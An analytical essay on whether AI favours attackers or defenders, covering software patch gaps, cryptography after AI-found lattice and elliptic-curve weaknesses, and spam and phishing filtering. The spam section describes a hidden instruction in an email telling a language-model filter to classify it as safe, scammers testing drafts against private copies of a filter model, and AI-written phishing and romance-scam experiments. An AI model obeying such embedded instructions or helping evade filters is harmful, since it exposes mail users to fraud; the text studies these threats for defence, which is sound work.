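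Amazon published a counterexample on the same day, November 24. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that attackers' agents found an unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a program for marking up medical images, in 11 minutes. The US government then told its agencies to patch it. Installing updates could not have prevented the attack, because no update for the flaw existed at the time. This single case doesn't contradict the NCSC, which was describing its own incidents, but it shows that attackers have started to use agents to discover flaws too.

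Dave Chismon, the NCSC's technology officer, expects AI to help attackers more, at least in the short term. The NCSC's annual review, however, says the "structural advantage will remain with defenders," because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. It adds that defenders will have this advantage only if they invest in it. Both views can be right if owning a system mainly helps organizations that can change it quickly.

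### One central update or thousands of separate ones

The time it takes to install a patch varies far more between kinds of software than the time it takes to write an exploit. The rates in this table are invented, but the contrast between the rows is realistic.

| How systems get the patch | Half install every | Exposed after 4 hours | Exposed after 4 days | Exposed after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
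| Automatic updates from the maker | 2 hours | 25% | almost none | almost none |
| Staff install it in a monthly routine | 15 days | 99% | 83% | 25% |
| Staff wait for a shutdown or for the manufacturer's approval | 180 days | 99.9% | 98% | 89% |
| Nobody installs it | never | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Defenders do better still when a service runs entirely on its maker's own computers, because the maker repairs it once and all customers are protected at the same moment. Outsiders never receive the old and new versions, so they can't compare them to find the flaw. Defenders of such services therefore get nearly the full benefit of a model that finds and fixes flaws faster. But a faulty update also reaches every customer at once, so the maker has to test updates carefully or release them in stages.

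PaperCut customers can use a version that the company hosts or run the program on their own machines. The campaign hit self-hosted servers, which each school or office has to patch itself. Educational institutions owned 204 of the 440 compromised servers, though GreyNoise attributes this mainly to who buys PaperCut. Only eight belonged to health or social care organizations and 13 to manufacturers, energy companies and similar businesses.

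Hospitals and factories often have a harder problem than a school with an old print server. A hospital can't restart a scanner while a patient is in it, and a factory loses production whenever it stops a line to update a controller. The owner may also need the manufacturer to approve or supply the update, as owners of industrial equipment did after Heartbleed. An AI model can shorten that wait by helping the manufacturer test the update, but it can't free a scanner that is in use or supply an update for a device whose manufacturer has closed.

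Such organizations can still protect themselves without installing every fix quickly. They can disconnect equipment from the internet or put a filter in front of it that a specialist company updates for all its customers. Blackpoint, a security company that also studied the PaperCut campaign, advised customers to restrict who could reach the server over the web, SC Media reports. These measures give a small organization some of the speed of a centrally updated service, but someone has to know that the equipment exists and decide to pay for the measures.

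Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames the slow cases on underspending by organizations that have long "got away with doing tech on the cheap" by keeping systems in use after their makers stopped supporting them. The British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause, which is close to what Arora, Telang and Xu proposed in reply to Rescorla. Liability would give makers a reason to release fixes sooner and to build products that update themselves. It would do less for equipment already installed, whose owners must either replace a machine that still works or keep running one that attackers can now study in an afternoon.

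## Cryptography: a defense built to survive an equally equipped attacker

Schools with PaperCut servers faced attackers who had the same software and AI models as everyone else. Cryptographers plan for such attackers from the start. Anderson notes that since the nineteenth century they have assumed the opponent knows the system's design, so only the key, a secret number the user can change at any time, must stay hidden. This rule is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published it in 1883. Both sides therefore already have the algorithm, the published method for encrypting and decrypting, and an AI model that anyone can run is one more thing they share.

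### Twenty bits against a millionfold speed-up

A key of k bits is a string of k zeros and ones, so there are 2^k possible keys. An attacker limited to brute force, trying keys one by one, has to try half of them on average. Each extra bit doubles the work, so twenty extra bits multiply it by 2^20, or 1,048,576, enough to offset a millionfold increase in the attacker's speed.

| Key length | Average search at a trillion keys per second | After a millionfold speed-up |
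|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 10 hours | 0.04 seconds |
| 76 bits | 1,200 years | 10 hours |
| 128 bits | 5 billion billion years | 5 trillion years |
| 148 bits | 6 trillion trillion years | 6 billion billion years |

Longer keys add little work for the user. AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key means about 40% more work for the user, but it makes the attacker's search 2^128 times longer. If everyone's computers become a million times faster, users can offset the attacker's gain by adding 20 bits to the key, and still encrypt far faster than before. Equal growth in computing power therefore widens the defender's advantage.

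Public-key cryptography lets two strangers agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear, and it lets anyone check a digital signature. It needs longer keys because attackers can solve the mathematical problems it relies on faster than by brute force. The best published attack on a typical 256-bit elliptic curve, for example, takes about 2^128 steps. Doubling the attacker's work takes two extra bits instead of one, so offsetting a millionfold speed-up takes 40 extra bits. RSA, an older system, needs keys of about 3,072 bits for similar protection. Even so, the user's work grows much more slowly than the attacker's as keys get longer.

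The calculation assumes that users lengthen their keys before attackers get the faster computers. It also leaves out flaws in encryption software, such as Heartbleed. Attackers find these flaws the same way they find any other vulnerability.

### When someone finds a shortcut

A new mathematical attack can remove the gap. At a trillion steps per second, a brute-force search for a 128-bit key takes billions of billions of years, but a shortcut that needs only 2^60 steps takes 13 days. Longer keys may not help much, because if the shortcut takes n^3 steps for a key of n bits, doubling the key length makes the attack only eight times harder.

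Until recently, finding such shortcuts took a few specialists years of work. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The other is an attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the full cipher. It is 200 to 1,000 times faster than earlier attacks, according to Human Progress' *AI Model Finds New Flaws in Weakened Encryption*, which is equivalent to shortening the key by about 8 to 10 bits. Neither attack affected any system in use.

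Shortcuts also tend to lead to further shortcuts, as happened with the processors banks used to protect cash machine PINs. Some manuals were available online, so the design was not really secret. But few outsiders studied it, so the banks also missed the public testing that Kerckhoffs's principle invites. Anderson concludes that related flaws can make a security system "very brittle."

Secrecy failed the banks a second time in February 2003. Citibank obtained an injunction against the reporting of flaws that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses at a trial, but the researchers had published their attacks in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded their report more than 110,000 times.

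A published algorithm that has survived decades of attempts to break it is in a much better position than the PIN processors were. But people made those attempts, and an AI model that searches differently, or just much more, would test the algorithm in a new way when billions of devices already depend on it.

### Slow replacements and recorded messages

Users can often get a longer key by changing a setting, but if their algorithm is broken, they and everyone they communicate with need to switch to a different one. The patch gap for a browser lasts days or weeks, while the equivalent gap for an algorithm lasts years.

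A large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, could break both RSA and elliptic curves, so governments and companies were already replacing them with post-quantum cryptography before the discoveries of late 2026. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), an executive order signed in June gives American agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems set up keys, until 2031 to change those systems' signatures, and until 2035 to finish the rest. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports instead that the order moved the final deadline from 2035 to 2030, and adds that Google's target is 2029. Hurst's *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) points out that military and intelligence agencies may have to keep equipment running for decades.

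Signatures are particularly slow to replace. A computer checks a website's identity by following a chain of signatures back to a root certificate it already trusts. If it still trusts even one root that uses a broken algorithm, an attacker can forge a chain from that root. Adding new signatures therefore gives no protection until the computer stops accepting the old ones. By contrast, a new algorithm for setting up keys protects a connection as soon as both computers use it.

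But no update can protect messages that someone has already recorded. Suppose a hospital must keep patient records secret for 20 years and needs four years to replace its encryption. The records it sends just before the switch must stay secret until 24 years from now. If someone finds a way to break the old algorithm before then, anyone who kept a copy of the records can read them. The NSA warns that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available."

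In cryptography, an attacker can copy encrypted data and wait for a better model to break the encryption. This leaves the defender worse off than a software maker, whose patch at least protects whatever attackers have not yet stolen.

### The lattice papers of November 30

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers presenting results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, the main type of post-quantum cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points. Finding the grid point closest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds. *Structured* lattices have an algebraic pattern that allows shorter keys and faster calculations than *unstructured* lattices, which lack it, but attackers may be able to exploit the pattern.

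One of the papers describes a new attack on structured lattices, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems, so the same model produced results for both attack and defense. Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices.

The attack matters because ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use structured lattices. ML-KEM sets up secret keys, and ML-DSA produces signatures. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM. The messaging services Signal and iMessage also use it.

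Anthropic had shared the results on November 16 with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack on the NIST standards needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. It would take far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way, though these versions are meant to be only about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key.

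The advance is in how the cost grows. Apart from smaller factors, the attack takes

n^(c × log₂ n)

steps, where n is the size of each structured part of the lattice and c is a number that depends on how many parts there are. If c were 1, raising n from 256 to 1,024 would raise the cost from 2^64 to 2^100. An attack whose cost doubled with each unit of n would go from 2^256 to 2^1024. For very large n, the new attack is therefore far cheaper than anyone had expected.

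But the standards keep n at 256 and add more parts to increase security, and c grows quickly with the number of parts. At n = 256 the attack takes 2^(64c) operations, so CIRG's estimate implies that c is above 15 even for the smallest versions. A future attack of this form would have to reduce c to about 2 to threaten them. In an update quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly said that the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can reduce c's dependence on the number of parts.

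CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack in the near future but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the work needed to break real systems. It recommends continuing the switch to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the old algorithms with far less effort. NIST said on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Two days earlier, Ryan had advised users of the standards to do nothing for the moment, since someone who changes keys or algorithms in a hurry may make a mistake that exposes more than the attack would.

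The PIN processors are a reason to take the longer-term danger seriously. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rest on closely related mathematics, so an improved attack could weaken both at once. Anthropic said that the findings "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices." In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson recalls asking, when NIST chose its standards, why it didn't accept larger keys in exchange for less structure. CIRG now urges NIST to standardize more systems based on different mathematics, even if less efficient.

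CIRG also recommends hybrids, which combine two algorithms so that a recorded message stays secret unless an attacker breaks both.

### The weaknesses that nobody has described

On December 2, two days after the lattice papers appeared, the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive American government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. It said frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use," but in a joint statement with two other government offices, it said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat." Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster switch the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

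British officials confirmed the next day that there was a previously undisclosed discovery about cryptography now in use, according to a Register report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). They too saw no immediate threat. Richard Horne of the NCSC told organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended "a measured approach" for most others.

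On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
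|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What is affected | Structured lattices, used in the new standards | Some cryptography now in use, not named |
| Is the method public? | Yes, with machine-checked proofs | No |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Yes, a very large one | Not stated |
| Danger at present | None in practice | "Not an immediate threat," according to the companies |
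| Main advice | Continue the switch to the new standards | Speed up the switch to the new standards |

The companies have not said how much an attack would cost, or whether both found the same weakness. Outsiders have tried to work out more from the NSA's guidance, which tells operators to look for certain algorithms, including most 256-bit elliptic curves. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that these curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum method would pose little threat without a much better quantum computer.

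Ryan Hurst is less sure about the curves. He says the NSA's earlier guidance already called for larger curves and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the same list with or without a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so an omitted algorithm isn't necessarily insecure. Their objections make the list weak evidence of a new attack, although the NSA's sudden urgency does suggest a serious cause.

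Accounts also conflict on whether RSA is affected. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and says he was briefed, told people to assume that the warning covers both RSA and elliptic curves. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that RSA is unaffected. Wang suspects that the NSA had known of a weakness in elliptic curves for years, but this is speculation.

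If Valsorda is right about the curves, users of the most widely available hybrid, which combines a 256-bit elliptic curve with ML-KEM, would depend on ML-KEM alone. ML-KEM is one of the standards whose long-term security the lattice papers put in question. The hybrid would still be much better than the curve by itself, because nobody has a practical attack on ML-KEM.

### Proofs that a computer can check

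Cryptographers used to need days or months to find out whether a claimed attack was real. In April 2024, Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten lattice cryptography, and it took eight days for two readers to find a mistake that invalidated it. Anthropic's lattice papers came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Anyone can download such a proof and run the check without having to trust the company or the model that wrote it.

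People still have to read the theorem. A Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't show that the statement means what the reader thinks it means, as Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor explain in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends a few extra tests when an AI wrote the code. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) notes that Anthropic published a list of places where the Lean versions of its lattice results differ from the papers. A reader who checks the theorem carefully can be certain that the lattice attack works for very large n, and will also see that it doesn't threaten anyone's messages today.

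Some attacks don't need a proof. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. He thinks Lean is most useful for subtle speed-ups that nobody can test by running them in full, such as the one against the weakened AES.

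Machine-checked proofs therefore make checking easy for both sides, unlike with exploits and patches. Attackers and defenders can be certain of a new result on the same day. An attacker then has to turn the theorem into a program and pay for the computing. Defenders have to replace the algorithm in every system that uses it, test that those systems still work, and persuade everyone they communicate with to do the same. They no longer have to argue about whether the attack is real, but that is a small part of a job that takes years.

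Another difference between the two sides is that an attacker can prove that an attack works, but a defender can't prove that no attack exists on the public-key systems in use. Hurst explains that cryptographers can often prove that breaking a scheme is as hard as solving some mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains an open question. Three of the four lattice papers strengthen the case for some systems without settling that question.

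Defenders have to rely instead on the record of failed attacks, which AI can extend quickly. Suppose cryptographers think there is a 10% chance that a practical attack on some system exists. If a model would find an existing attack half the time, and it searches and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If the model would find it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. CIRG asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent, because nobody can judge how strong the evidence from a failed search is without those details.

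In July, Green was hopeful about this use of AI. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, he wrote that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is in the middle of choosing new ones. Defenders can easily avoid a weakness found in a proposal like HAWK, but the December findings are much harder to deal with because they concern algorithms already in use.

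### Whether to warn defenders or tell everyone

Anthropic gave outside reviewers two weeks with the lattice results before publishing them, but the main paper's title got out early. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had been briefed, posted a hash of the title, a digital fingerprint he could use later to prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then used two public AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. A strong hash protects a random key because there are too many possibilities to try, but a paper in a known field has far fewer plausible titles.

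Aaronson asked why Anthropic didn't release the paper once rumors had started, since it posed no immediate danger. He has a good point, because publishing an attack that nobody can carry out gives criminals nothing to use and lets every cryptographer work on the problem. The two-week wait had some value too, because CIRG had its assessment ready on the day of publication and advised people not to abandon the new standards.

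The case for secrecy is stronger for the December weaknesses, because attackers might be able to use them. A private warning also works better here than for most software flaws. A software patch often shows attackers where the flaw was, but a company can switch to NIST's post-quantum standards, which were public before these discoveries, without learning or revealing anything about the attack.

Secrecy can delay the switch if organizations ignore a warning that gives no details. Suppose that after such a warning, half of the remaining systems switch every year, while full publication would scare organizations into switching four times as fast. If the companies publish the method at once, and attackers can use it immediately, the average system is exposed for 4.3 months. If they just issue the warning, a system is exposed only if a hostile group finds the method independently before the system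 switches.

| Chance each year that a hostile group finds the method | Average exposure with a warning only |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 months |
| 20% | 4.2 months |
| 50% | 8.7 months |
| 90% | 13 months |

By this measure, a warning is better when the yearly chance is below about 20%, and publication is better when it is higher. The comparison somewhat understates the case for a warning, because publication exposes each system to every capable attacker instead of one group. If publication didn't make anyone switch faster, the average exposure would be 17 months, which is longer than in any row of the table. Many organizations couldn't switch within months no matter how frightened they were, so a warning was probably the better choice in December.

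It may not stay that way for long. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that the chance of another discovery is not small, though the evidence would be stronger if they had said they found the same weakness. The companies acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs." They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks, but neither measure affects a model trained elsewhere.

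Those who knew first also had more time to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving up their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that the switch will be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organizations without the money or staff to move quickly. These organizations received the public warning on December 2, without the details they would need to decide which systems to replace first.

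## Spam filtering: the same model writing and judging messages

If a spam filter judges only the wording of a message, anyone with a copy of the filter can keep rewriting a message until the copy accepts it. Encryption can stay secure even when an attacker has a copy of the algorithm, because the key is secret, but this kind of filter has no key. Mail providers such as Google and Microsoft therefore also use evidence that isn't in any copy of the filter, mainly the sender's past behavior and patterns across millions of mailboxes.

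### How a filter weighs a message

Besides the text, spam filters consider the sender's reputation, based on what an address, domain or server has sent before. Authentication establishes whether a message came from the domain it names. The domain's owner publishes a list of its mail servers and a key for checking signatures, and the receiving server compares the message with both. This doesn't prove that the owner is honest, since a criminal can register a new domain and authenticate it correctly. Filters also check where links lead and how many similar messages are arriving elsewhere.

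The spam filters that became popular in the early 2000s combined evidence using Bayes' rule. For each piece of evidence, a Bayesian filter divides how often it occurs in spam by how often it occurs in genuine mail. The filter then multiplies the starting odds that a message is spam by all of these ratios. In an invented example, half of incoming messages are spam, so the odds start at 1:1, and the filter blocks any message whose odds of being spam rise above 1,000:1.

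| Evidence | Crude spam | Rewritten by AI | Rewritten and sent from a hijacked account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Sender | 20 (new domain) | 20 (new domain) | 0.05 (long, clean record) |
| Links | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Odds that the message is spam | 10,000:1 | 100:1 | 1:4 |

If AI makes spam read exactly like genuine mail, the wording no longer counts for or against it, but the filter keeps its other evidence. An attacker who hijacks a real person's account also takes over that person's good reputation. (The multiplication assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which is only roughly true.)

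Spammers have adapted to each kind of evidence used to detect spam. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) explains that lists of known spamming machines drove spammers to send through other people's hijacked computers, while text filters drove them to make every message different. Storm, a large network of hijacked computers, filled in templates with words from lists, so it could produce many different versions of a message long before language models could.

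Filters later moved from counting words to more complex machine learning, and some now have a language model read each message. One such system, ChatSpamDetector, gives GPT-4 the email's header as well as its text, according to *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026).

### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million emails

Kanich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet and changed the links in some of its spam to lead to a copy of the advertised online pharmacy that could not take payment. Over 26 days, Storm's machines tried to send about 348 million of these emails, and mail servers accepted roughly 83 million. The emails brought 10,522 visitors and 28 attempted purchases, which would have totaled $2,731.88.

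The researchers also added their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists. Gmail put about one in 15,000 of the pharmacy emails in the inbox, Yahoo one in 58,000, and Hotmail none. Hotmail refused most of Storm's messages outright, while Gmail accepted many and sorted them into the spam folder. Of the machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a public blacklist. Most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive any instructions, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half. Because the blacklist lists machines, a spammer can't escape it by writing better emails.

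Storm needed about 12.4 million emails for each sale. Spam services charged just under $80 per million emails, so a customer would have paid almost $1,000 for a sale worth about $98. Kanich and colleagues infer that Storm's operators were probably advertising for themselves, at a much lower cost. The researchers warn against applying these rates to other campaigns, but the narrow margin suggests that some spammers would have to give up if filters improved slightly.

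### Testing against a copy

If a provider has an open-weight model judge the text of every message, a scammer can download the model and run the same check privately. If the model flags 97% of the scammer's drafts, and each draft passes or fails independently, the scammer needs an average of 33 drafts to find one that passes, and 100 drafts give a 95% chance of at least one. The provider never receives the rejected drafts, so it can't learn from them.

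Suppose the provider's other evidence stops 80% of the scammer's messages regardless of their wording. Without private testing, 3% of the remaining 20% reach an inbox, which is 0.6% of all the messages. If the scammer tests messages on a private copy of the model first, the full 20% get through. That is about 33 times as many, but rewriting can't raise the share above 20%.

The provider can also make the scammer's copy less useful by training its own filter further on its own mail or by keeping its instructions to the model secret. If only 30% of the drafts that pass the scammer's copy also pass the provider's version, the share of all drafts that reach an inbox falls from 20% to 6%.

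A scammer can also test messages on the real filter by opening a few accounts and checking where the messages land. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Many mail programs blocked the ordinary spam they wanted to use as a comparison, so they reworded it until every program they tested accepted it. Such a test covers all the evidence the filter uses, including the sender's reputation. But it also gives the provider the sender's domain, links and successive drafts, which may be enough to block the campaign before it starts.

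Spammers already use AI to produce several versions of a message. Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, reports that attackers run A/B tests to find which version works best. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda estimated that AI had written at least 51% of the spam in their data by April 2025. Shein also reports that Asaf Cidon of Columbia thinks AI-written spam is nothing to worry about as long as it remains text-based.

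The study's lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to remove typos and grammatical errors and had not changed their strategies. These findings cover only messages that somebody had recognized as spam, so they can't show how many better-written messages went unnoticed.

Using a language model as the judge also creates a weakness. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) includes hidden commands among the attacks that such a filter must withstand. For example, an email might contain an instruction to classify it as safe. A Bayesian filter only counts words, so it has no instructions to override.

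### One hundred attacks in a million messages

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful links, and spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. It is rare compared with ordinary mail, so even an accurate filter is hard to use.

Suppose 100 of a million messages are malicious. A filter that catches 97% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine messages raises 97 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones. The same filter works very well against bulk spam because bulk spam is common.

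| | Bulk spam | Spear phishing, all mail checked | Spear phishing, only unfamiliar senders checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages checked | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 20,000 |
| Malicious messages among them | 500,000 | 100 | 95 |
| Malicious messages flagged | 485,000 | 97 | 92 |
| Genuine messages flagged | 2,500 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Share of flagged messages that are malicious | 99.5% | 1.9% | 48% |

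In the last column, the provider first uses its records to set aside mail from people the recipient already corresponds with. This leaves 2% of the genuine messages and 95 of the 100 attacks. The model is no better than before, but almost half of its alarms are now correct. (In practice its error rate might be higher for this group, because genuine messages from strangers look more suspicious.)

False alarms cost users much more than failed attacks cost the attacker. A lost message may be a job offer or an invoice. If each lost message costs $1 on average, the 5,000 false alarms in the middle column cost users $5,000. The 97 blocked emails cost the attacker less than $5, assuming the price of about five cents each that Heiding and colleagues paid in 2024. Blocking is worthwhile only if each malicious message would have done at least 52 times as much harm as losing a genuine one. When the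 provider checks only unfamiliar senders, that ratio falls to about 1.1.

The provider also has to pay for reading all the genuine mail. If the model costs a tenth of a cent per message, checking a million messages costs $1,000, while checking only the 20,000 from unfamiliar senders costs $20.

A filter can deliver suspicious messages with a warning instead of hiding them, so that false alarms do less harm. But about 98% of the warnings in the middle column would be wrong, and people would soon stop reading them. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made this point about security warnings in general in a 2012 paper on how scammers choose their victims.

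### Experiments with AI-written phishing

Heiding and colleagues had the same model write phishing emails and detect them. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who thought they were joining a study of targeted marketing. An AI tool searched the web for information about each person in two of the four groups, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails.

| Email | Share of recipients who clicked the link |
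|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, reworded to pass filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI, with a person correcting mistakes | 56% |

A fully automated email cost about four cents in computing, plus a cent for domains, while researching and writing one by hand took 34 minutes. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment can't show that AI and human experts were exactly equal, but both clearly did better than ordinary spam.

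The researchers then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious 363 phishing emails and 18 genuine ones were. It caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the genuine ones. The results by category imply that the ten it missed were all everyday phishing emails from online databases, and that it caught all 300 or so AI-written ones. It had written about 100 of those itself, and more than half of the people who received its emails in the experiment had clicked the link.

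But nobody had revised the emails to get past the detector, as a scammer with a copy of the detector could. Many of the emails also came from the same template, and the model often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, a clue that an attacker using a hijacked account would have removed.

The test also provides little evidence about the rate of false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 15% of genuine emails would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 18. The researchers would have needed to test about 600 genuine emails, with no false alarms, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%.

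Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI increases attackers' incentives far more than it helps defenders. They estimate that a successful scam brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, a rate they borrowed from legitimate marketing. An AI-written email would then earn $1.72 on average and cost five cents plus a minute of the scammer's time. That estimate uses the click rates from their experiment, in which the emails did not have to get past the AI detector. If a filter stopped 97% of them, average revenue would fall to about five cents and the profit would disappear. If private testing got 20% into inboxes, as in the earlier example, average revenue would be 34 cents and the emails would be profitable again. The paper's results therefore don't settle which side gains more.

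The cost also makes AI personalization a poor way to sell pills, though it is still a good way to steal from people who have more to lose. At four cents each, the 12.4 million emails Storm sent per sale would have cost almost $500,000.

A much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, involved 7,700 people. An automated system looked up each person's email address on the web and wrote a message based on what it found. These messages received almost three times as many clicks as generic ones written by either people or AI, which indicates that the advantage came from information about the target rather than from fluent writing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used public social media data instead. For ethical reasons, its researchers did not test the emails on the people they targeted. They had one group of participants rate how suspicious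 AI-written emails seemed and another group rate real phishing emails. These ratings don't measure how many targets would have clicked.

Detectors can recognize some AI-written phishing without having been trained on any. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism* trained a small model only on older phishing emails and harmless ones. The model reached an F1 score of 91% on 333 AI-written spear-phishing emails. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The share of correct alarms falls when attacks are rarer, so the score would be much lower in a mailbox where only one message in 10,000 is malicious.

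Checking whether AI wrote a message is less promising. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026), which reports on a contest in detecting AI-written text, notes that paraphrasing still seriously threatens accuracy. It mentions research on two other defenses, hiding a statistical mark in a model's output and keeping a record of everything the model writes. Both require whoever runs the model to cooperate, which a scammer running an open-weight model won't do. Many people also use AI to write honest emails, so even a perfect detector of AI text would not be a good detector of phishing.

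### Why scammers filter their victims

Scammers also have a problem with false positives, which for them are people who reply but never pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this problem to explain why so many scammers mention Nigeria when a more believable story would get more replies. On a website that collects scam emails, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. Anyone who looks up such a story quickly learns that it is a scam.

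Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but answering the replies takes hours of work. If C is the cost of a conversation that leads nowhere and G is the net gain from a victim who pays, then replying to everyone is profitable only if the share of people who would pay is above

C/(G + C)

If a wasted conversation costs a scammer $20 and a victim brings in $2,000, the scam is profitable only if more than one in 101 people who reply pay. An absurd story drives away nearly everyone who would later become suspicious, so a larger share of those who reply are likely to pay. In software, an attacker can often check whether an exploit works by running it. A scammer needs a long conversation to find out whether someone will pay, and the absurd story reduces the number of wasted conversations.

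AI changes the calculation by making the conversation itself cheap. The next table compares human staff, at $20 per wasted conversation, with AI, at 20 cents. The numbers of replies are invented.

| First email | Replies | People who would pay | Profit with human staff | Profit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 500 | 20 | $30,400 | $39,904 |
| Believable | 10,000 | 50 | −$99,000 | $98,010 |

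Scammers with human staff can profit only from the absurd email. With AI, the believable email earns more than twice as much, and the number of victims rises from 20 to 50. The additional victims are more cautious people, whom scammers used to ignore because finding them among the skeptics cost too much.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, provide evidence that AI can handle such conversations. They studied romance-baiting, in which criminals win a person's trust over weeks or months, then steer them to a fake cryptocurrency investment. They interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work in scam compounds. In one division of about 300 people, 87% found victims and built trust, mostly by following scripts, before handing them to senior staff who took the money. Insiders reported that scam organizations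 already used language models widely.

In a week-long trial, 22 volunteers each exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, one of whom was an AI. The volunteers trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with a request from it, compared with 18% for the human operators. The sample is small, and a volunteer in a study risks less than someone who sends money to a stranger. Three widely used filters for harmful content flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations the researchers tested. The filters look for content such as threats and hate speech, while romance-baiting is mostly friendly talk.

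Herley suggested fighting scammers with decoys, which pretend to be victims and waste the scammers' time. Some volunteers do this by hand. If the scammers use human staff, 1,520 AI decoys at 20 cents per conversation would wipe out the $30,400 profit from the absurd email in the example, and defenders would spend only $304. If the scammers also use AI, defenders would need about 490,000 decoys to wipe out the $98,010 profit from the believable email. Defenders would then spend $98,010, as much as the scammers would lose. Equal access thus removes the advantage that AI decoys have over human scammers.

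### Advantages that do not come with the model

The model helps both sides write fluently, research quickly and read messages carefully. If only wording mattered, the sender would have the advantage, because the sender can test drafts in private and needs only one that passes. The provider has an advantage because it sits between senders and millions of recipients.

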